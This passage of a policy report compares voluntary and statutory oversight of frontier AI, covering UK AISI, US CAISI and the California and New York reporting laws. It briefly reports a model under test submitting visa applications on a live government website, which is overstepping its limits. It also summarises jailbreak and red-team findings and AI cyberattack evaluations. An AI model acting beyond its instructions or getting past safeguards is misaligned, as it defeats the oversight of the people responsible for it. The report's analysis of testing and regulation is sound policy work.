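That defence depends on the NRC being able to find serious problems itself and act on them. A well-known test is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left the following year, after INPO had sent the company a scathing letter. INPO's confidential advice was not enough to bring change until the regulator stepped in.

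Peer reviewers can also miss risks. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's reviews focused on how people operated plants and largely left out whether the design could withstand an extreme event such as a large tsunami. More candour from operators would not have helped much, because the reviews barely covered the subject. WANO later extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

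### What an adviser hears and what a regulator hears

The history of ASRS supports the argument that people tell an adviser more than they tell a regulator because they risk less by doing so. Reynard went further and argued that compulsory systems may collect more reports, but that these can be superficial because people are unsure how the authorities will use them. This is plausible, though Reynard ran a voluntary system himself and cited no study comparing the two.

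The main objection to voluntary reporting is that a company can leave out whatever would embarrass it. NASA warns that an airline running its own reporting system may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Kolt and colleagues add that AI developers may withhold information unless they are sure that their competitors will take the same risks. A regulator can demand the missing result from every company at once and punish false answers, but this works only if companies think the regulator might find out what they left out.

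Research on environmental law offers some evidence that both the threat of punishment and protection from it increase disclosure. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In a 2008 paper, they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. However, the study could not count the violations that companies did not disclose. It also concerned breaches of existing rules, whereas a newly discovered AI capability may not break any.

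An adviser that depends on goodwill may also soften its findings, a form of what political scientists call capture. ASRS is fairly safe from this because its funding comes mainly from the FAA and its information comes from many thousands of people, none of whom could harm it much by not reporting. It has also published findings that the FAA disliked. According to an aviation magazine that Eisenbraun quotes, a 1979 ASRS report contradicted the FAA's projections about near collisions.

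An AI institute that tests models by agreement is in a weaker position because it may depend on a handful of companies. If one withdrew, the institute would lose much of its work, and its staff would know this when they drafted a critical report. They might soften the wording or delay publication until after the model's release. Outsiders would struggle to prove this because they could not see the earlier draft.

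INPO depends even more on the companies it reviews, since they pay for it, but each of them has a reason to want the others' weaknesses exposed and fixed. AI developers share this interest to some extent, because an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, while most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a developer has more to lose than a utility did by showing its problems to its peers.

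Regulators have a different problem, which is that companies may answer them defensively. Once a regulator can use an answer as evidence, the company's lawyers will want to check or write it. They may interpret the question as narrowly as they can defend and volunteer nothing else. Reynard described something similar in accident investigations, where fear of liability often prevented timely and accurate fact-finding even when the crew had survived. If a regulator asked an AI developer for every test result on a released model, the developer might truthfully list them all but leave out worse results from a version built a month earlier.

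### A worked example with invented figures

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company's own tests reveal a serious flaw in a model's safeguards. If the finding leads to enforcement, it will cost the company €200 million in fines, delays and lost sales. If the company tells an advisory institute, the institute's experts will provide help worth €20 million in fixing the flaw.

The company does not know whether the institute will pass the finding on to a regulator, but assumes that enforcement would follow if it did. If the chance that the institute passes it on is 5%, the expected cost of telling the institute is 5% of €200 million, or €10 million. This is less than the help is worth, so the company tells the institute. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is €100 million and the company does not tell it. At 10%, the expected cost equals the value of the help.

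Now suppose a regulator demands the finding directly. Disclosing it will cost the company the full €200 million. Concealing it costs nothing unless the regulator finds out, in which case the fine is €600 million. The company conceals the finding only if the chance of detection is below one third, because only then is the expected fine less than €200 million.

| Who asks | Chance that matters | Expected cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | What the company does |
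|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 5% chance of onward transfer | €10m, less €20m of help | None | Tells |
| Institute | 50% chance of onward transfer | €100m, less €20m of help | None | Keeps quiet |
| Regulator | 10% chance of detection | €200m | €60m | Conceals |
| Regulator | 40% chance of detection | €200m | €240m | Discloses |

Whether the institute or the regulator hears about the flaw therefore depends on how well the institute keeps information confidential and how likely the regulator's inspectors are to find the flaw themselves. Larger fines help the regulator, but even fines as large as those the AI Act allows deter little if the company is confident that nobody will find out.

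The example assumes, among other simplifications, that a company caught concealing the flaw pays only the €600 million. If it also had to bear the original €200 million, it would conceal only when the chance of detection was below one quarter. Employees who might report the flaw to the authorities would raise the chance of detection. The company would also have to guess these probabilities, and a single leak from the institute could make every other developer revise its guess.

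The example also treats disclosure as all or nothing, when a company could describe the flaw vaguely or mention only part of it. The company could also avoid having anything to disclose by never running the test. The example treats the institute and the regulator as alternatives, too. Where both exist, a company that expects the regulator to find the flaw anyway has less to lose by telling the institute first, which is one way a regulator's powers could help an adviser. Finally, the sums include only the company's own gains and losses, not the harm to others if the flaw stays secret and nobody fixes it.

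## The UK AI Security Institute: access by voluntary agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. Like NASA in American aviation, it cannot punish anyone who gives it information, but Britain has no regulator for advanced AI that could require companies to hand over information they leave out.

### Powers and limits

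No statute gives UK AISI powers of its own, so it can do roughly what any team of civil servants can do: hire scientists, test models that companies let it use, publish results and advise ministers. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, its training data or a record of an incident. It also cannot delay a release, attach conditions to one or fine anybody. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety.

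UK AISI's place in government does give companies one reason to grant it access voluntarily. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A developer can test whether its model knows published chemistry, for instance, but may not know which details would alarm a government weapons expert.

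### What the agreements contain

Under the agreements, UK AISI receives models from the major developers before deployment and assesses their capabilities and risks, according to The Indian Express. As earlier sections described, its published work shows that it has also received non-public versions of safety classifiers, models without some of their safeguards, and the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models.

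*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard names for levels of access: black-box for a model's outputs alone, white-box for its internals, and grey-box for anything in between. On this scale, UK AISI's known access is mostly grey-box.

The detailed terms of the agreements are not public. A scientist who relies on UK AISI's findings would want to know how long before release a company must provide its model, which findings the institute must keep confidential, and whether the company can comment on a report before publication. A company could use such a review to point out factual errors or trade secrets, but also to argue for softer wording. Without the terms, readers cannot tell whether a test found nothing or the institute agreed to withhold the results.

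*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents with the international network of institutes by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test results after a model's release. Before release, they would withhold those results, except perhaps from a trusted ally, because a leak could help the developer's competitors or another country. Companies might stop cooperating after a leak, and an institute without legal powers could do little about it.

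Under this scheme, the network would get the methods freely and the results late. That would suit an annual scientific report reasonably well, but it would not help a government elsewhere prepare for a model before its release.

### Access from 2023 to 2026

Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release. Six months later, *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access UK AISI had requested. Where companies did grant access, UK AISI could usually only send prompts through a programming interface, and could not examine the training data.

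The arrangement worked better later that year. In November 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart published the results of their first joint pre-deployment test, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published results for OpenAI's o1 in December. Both companies had already released the models when the results came out.

By December 2025, UK AISI had enough material for a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026, it published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within weeks of each other. Access was disrupted in September 2026, when the White House intervened, and resumed in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,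 then said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Access therefore improved between early 2024 and early 2026 without any change in the law, most likely because UK AISI became more useful to developers. It could offer them skilled testers and government expertise. It could also make a company's claim that its model is unusually dangerous or unusually safe more credible by confirming it. If so, voluntary access has a limit, because a company has less reason to seek a test when it expects the results to embarrass it.

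### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its findings later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The hardest test the model passed used a simulated company network that UK AISI calls "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.

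Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply that its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of its lead came from the three successful attempts.

UK AISI also gave Mythos Preview shorter exercises that each test one skill. The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. UK AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching it.

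UK AISI needed long periods of access to an unreleased model for these tests. Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the ten attempts could have used a billion. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The institute did not need the weights or the training data, because it supplied the simulated network and only had to run the model in it.

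A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

An outside scientist can check some of this evidence with a calculator. With so few attempts, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes to six could also be partly luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not, and this is further evidence that it was better.

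Scientists can also judge whether the conclusions fit the test. UK AISI disclosed that its simulated networks had no active defenders, often lacked security features found in real ones, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network. It also published a paper describing The Last Ones in more detail.

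Most outside scientists cannot repeat the test because Anthropic restricted access to the model. UK AISI's post does not record what the model did in each attempt, so readers cannot tell whether the three successes followed the same route or why the other attempts failed. UK AISI also does not say whether Anthropic had switched off any safeguards. If some were on, the results may understate what the underlying model can do.

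Comparisons with earlier models also need care. UK AISI has added harder cyber tests as models have improved, so Stephenson Harwood is only partly right that the institute has run the same tests since 2023. Some older models had much lower token limits. GPT-4o, for example, could use only 10 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. UK AISI's chart shows progress at each level of token use, so readers can compare the models at 10 million tokens.

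Testing models from several companies also lets UK AISI estimate how fast the whole field is moving. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though UK AISI could not yet say whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, which UK AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Pouget and colleagues hoped an intermediary would supply this sort of evidence, because no developer can produce it from its own models alone.

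### Testing GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

In September 2026 UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The public cannot repeat that test, even though the model is now out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI was restricting those features because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model is also trained so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher whose questions look suspicious could therefore be studying a more restricted model than ordinary customers use.

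Assessors need such tests because safeguards can fail, and anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Most assessors will have to trust whoever ran the test, so an institute's reputation for accuracy matters more than it would if other laboratories could repeat the work.

### Criticisms of voluntary testing

Much of the criticism of UK AISI concerns what companies can withhold from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company gives the testers one version of a model and builds its products on another. Small changes to a product can alter how the model behaves and may override its safety features. The two Mythos Preview results support this concern, since the scores changed considerably within a month. But they also show that UK AISI can follow a model from version to version when its developer agrees. UK AISI also designs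 its own tests, so a company does not necessarily control how its model is tested, even if it chooses which version to provide.

Time also limits testing. The British and American institutes acknowledged that they had limited time and resources for their joint tests in 2024. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to show one that doesn't exist, so its results are best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Testing can continue after release, as it did with Mythos Preview, but those findings cannot influence the decision to release the model.

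The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection is that UK AISI cannot stop a release. It compared the arrangement to testing new drugs against the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It argued that tests are meaningful only if they are backed by a legal power to block a release. Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

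The government has answered that cooperation gets problems fixed. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, Narayan describes UK AISI working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are in wide use. Cooperation does not help if a developer disagrees with the findings and releases the system anyway. But scientists can learn from an accurate test of a dangerous model even if no one has the power to keep it off the market, so the Ada Lovelace Institute goes too far in claiming that tests are meaningless without that power.

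Critics also point out that UK AISI depends on the goodwill of companies and on the American government. Narayan conceded in October 2026 that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", although he was confident that testing would continue.

UK AISI has criticised the industry as a whole despite this dependence. In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed by its two directors and published on 30 November 2026, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. This is some evidence of independence, though naming one company whose safeguards were inadequate would have been a harder test.

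Another worry is that UK AISI's growing focus on security will reduce what it can publish. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that bodies that scrutinise AI have moved from "safety" towards "security", and that governments increasingly treat models as national capabilities to control, which weakens the usual expectations of debate and disclosure. UK AISI has continued to publish detailed cyber results since it changed its name in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how much more it would have published without the shift towards security.

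### Effects on developers' safeguards

The clearest evidence that UK AISI influences companies comes from Charnock and colleagues, who reported that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards after British and American testers bypassed them.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides broader but weaker evidence. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, according to Computer Weekly. The institute's findings may have helped, but developers also run their own attacks, hire other testers and learn from real misuse. The reported times do not show how much each of these contributed.

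A finding can still have an effect after a company has fixed the original problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. If a company adds a jailbreak reported by UK AISI to its routine checks, every later model has to withstand it.

In all these examples, the developer could fix the faults without abandoning a release. The examples show that companies will accept technical help from an advisory body, but not that they would delay or cancel an important product on its advice.

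### The debate over statutory powers

The Labour government's earlier plans would have given UK AISI a basis in law. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, points out that Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for technology, had said Labour would make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. It also says the government had promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. The government was at one stage drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, but Parliament has not passed one.

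Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain had at least 13 regulators whose work touched on AI but none dedicated to it, according to *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, Computer Weekly's report on evidence the committee heard in February. The regulators had warned that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

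The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to develop superintelligence. This goes well beyond giving UK AISI a right to test such systems.

On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any. In a speech on 12 October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he also announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

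Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she adds that even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack. If so, UK AISI would hear about an incident from the victim, who might know little about the model involved. The developer could still decide whether to explain what went wrong.

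On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session of Parliament. It listed ten gaps in the current arrangements, including no legal power to obtain models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment. A new regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and UK AISI would give them technical evidence.

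The main proposals differ over whether UK AISI itself should hold the powers.

| Proposal | Who would hold the powers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024 | UK AISI and existing sector regulators | Obtain models, training data and documents; block releases |
| ControlAI | UK AISI, as an independent regulator | Set and enforce safety standards |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | A single AI regulator | To be set out in a comprehensive AI bill |
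| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | A new regulator, separate from UK AISI | Require checks; pause training; delay or prohibit releases |

Giving the powers to UK AISI would place them with staff who already know how to test the models, but it could also make companies more cautious about what they tell those staff. A separate regulator would leave UK AISI with some of the independence from the regulator that helped NASA collect reports from pilots. But the new regulator would probably rely on UK AISI's expertise, and if the institute passed on its findings, companies would soon treat the two bodies as one. The committee's design would therefore need rules, like those in NASA's reporting system, on which findings UK AISI may share with the regulator and how the regulator may use them.

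A British law would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That might persuade a reluctant company, but a company that Washington had told to withhold its model would have to disobey one of the two governments or leave the British market.

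Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that AI could require more, perhaps partly funded by industry fees. The government's October 2026 budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

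By the end of November, Burnham was calling for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He planned to seek it through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027. In the meantime, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could still decline.

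## The United States: voluntary testing at CAISI and compulsory reports to other bodies

In the United States, the government body that tests AI systems is separate from those that can demand reports from developers. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing and, like UK AISI, depends on agreements with developers. Legal duties to report came first from a presidential order, which the next president revoked, and then from state laws that require developers to report to an emergency office in California and a financial regulator in New York. In October 2026, a White House task force added its own demand, though its legal basis is uncertain.

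### The agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

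In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a wider turn away from safety in the agency's work on AI. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons, compares American systems with foreign ones, and looks for backdoors in rivals' models. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty makes CAISI an awkward source for the EU AI Office or an international scientific panel. If CAISI found an American model dangerous, a foreign government could use the finding to justify the regulation that CAISI is meant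 to resist.

(The page's title reflects another change of name. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI.)

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then renegotiated the two earlier ones to fit its new instructions. All five agreements allow testing before and after release. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a group of national security specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore be showing it to several other agencies too.

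NIST did not say in either announcement how long before release a company must hand over a model, or whether the company can ask CAISI to keep a result out of a public report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### What CAISI has published

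CAISI's best-known tests of American models are the ones it ran jointly with UK AISI in late 2024. Since then its public assessments have mostly covered Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on three models from DeepSeek. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

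Both companies publish their models' weights, so CAISI could download the models without an agreement, and outside scientists can do the same and check the results. CAISI's agreements matter most for unreleased American models, where nobody outside can repeat its work, but it has published least about that work. CAISI might have been able to tell an assessor how an unreleased American model compared with GLM-5.2, but the assessor could not have found the answer in published work.

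CAISI later stopped publishing its research, according to a November 2026 Associated Press investigation reproduced in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November, CAISI's page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news. The institute helped write guidance on incidents in October, but scientists cannot learn from such guidance how a particular model performed.

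Money and staffing may explain some of this. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. One director served only days in April 2026 and the next served a few months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. The investigation also found that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) presents this as a threat to CAISI's independence. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings in deference to industry, while others think that closeness to the president could gain CAISI more influence and money. The account of the new arrangement comes from two anonymous former officials and does not show that anyone has changed a finding.

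NIST has two projects that could help outside scientists study developers' data. One is a collaboration with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without the data leaving their owner. NIST intends it to meet both developers' security requirements and researchers' need for rigour. For instance, a scientist could submit a program that counts certain failures in a company's test logs and receive the count without seeing the logs. This would be more flexible than a fixed public summary, but the company would still decide which logs to make available.

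The other is a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that NIST set up in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six working groups, including one on testing and another on chemical and biological security. The consortium includes academic scientists, so CAISI has an existing audience outside government. But FedScoop reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so scientists who are not members have little to use.

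### How voluntary the agreements are

A company that refuses to work with CAISI breaks no law, but it may upset a government that it needs for other reasons. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers export controls on advanced technology. The government is also a customer, and on 5 June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Companies may therefore keep contracts and export licences in mind even if their agreements with CAISI do not mention them.

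By then the US government had also shown that it would intervene directly. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. By 14 June the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to some of its models on national security grounds (Wallis, 2026, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*). The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. In September the administration put similar pressure on developers by asking them to withhold new models from UK AISI.

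Companies also appear to cooperate because they want to. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, well before these interventions, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Meta appears in neither the 2024 nor the May 2026 announcement, so a large developer could apparently stay out for at least some time. The agreements probably leave a company free to decline a particular test, but less free to withdraw altogether without worrying about the consequences.

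The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also created a second route for voluntary testing, in which CAISI has a minor part. The order sets out the following steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the protection of secret government systems, helps to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.
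2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

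The order requires confidentiality and protection for intellectual property, but it only asks the responsible departments to consult the secretary of commerce, through NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but notes how much new machinery it creates. A White House official said the framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

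The secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed test of hacking ability could teach attackers which techniques work. But it also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes having the standards checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not take money from developers. This would make the NSA's conclusions more reliable, but outside scientists would still have to take them on trust.

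### The 2023 order to report

The federal government once required AI developers to report to it, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information under that law risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large AI company, but the threat of prison might concern its executives.

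The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach this number. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

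Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of events and self-replication. The order did not give the department a right to test the models itself.

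Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the reporting threshold for a model in less than 12 days. These reports could alert the government to a training run that a developer had failed to mention.

The administration announced the start of safety test reporting in January 2024, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024), a Greek account, reports that the Commerce Department also proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training powerful models. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make developers' reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when Trump took office on 20 January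 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, and the duty to report ended after about a year.

The reports could have given the government information about upcoming models, which a test of a finished model does not. They were of little use to outside scientists. Under the Defense Production Act, a company can ask the government to keep its information confidential, and the government may then disclose it only if the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The order did not provide for sending the reports to scientific assessors.

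CAISI's voluntary agreements lasted longer than this legal duty. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 survived the change of president, although CAISI renegotiated them. The new president ended the compulsory reports with one signature. The duty would have been harder to remove if Congress had written it into law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

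Reports of critical safety incidents, due within 15 days, go to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
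- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that defeats the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk

These definitions leave out many events that scientists would want to study. In 2026 an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications through a live government website, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic would probably not have had to report this to California, unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A database built from SB 53 reports would therefore be a poor guide to how often agents exceed their instructions.

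New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is modelled largely on California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly can report later. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which has long experience of supervising companies but is new to AI.

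| | 2023 executive order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results, large clusters | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
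| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to test models | None | None | None |
| Information for scientists | No set provision | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the office |

The attorney general in each state can sue for the penalties. These are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. In California, SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which gives the state another way to find out what companies conceal.

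California's summary will be the nearest American equivalent to the filtered publication that Pouget and colleagues proposed. It will probably contain little detail at first, because there are so few developers that even anonymised details could identify a company. The underlying reports are exempt from requests under the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the federal government after considering trade secrets and security, so they could reach CAISI, whose staff would know how to interpret them. SB 53 does not require the office to share the reports, or CAISI to respond to them.

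Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, and a developer that operates nationally may need to report the same event to several states on different timetables. Companies reasonably object to this, and some in Washington want a single federal framework. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would create one and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state duties without replacing them, developers would have no general legal duty to report AI incidents.

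### The White House accord

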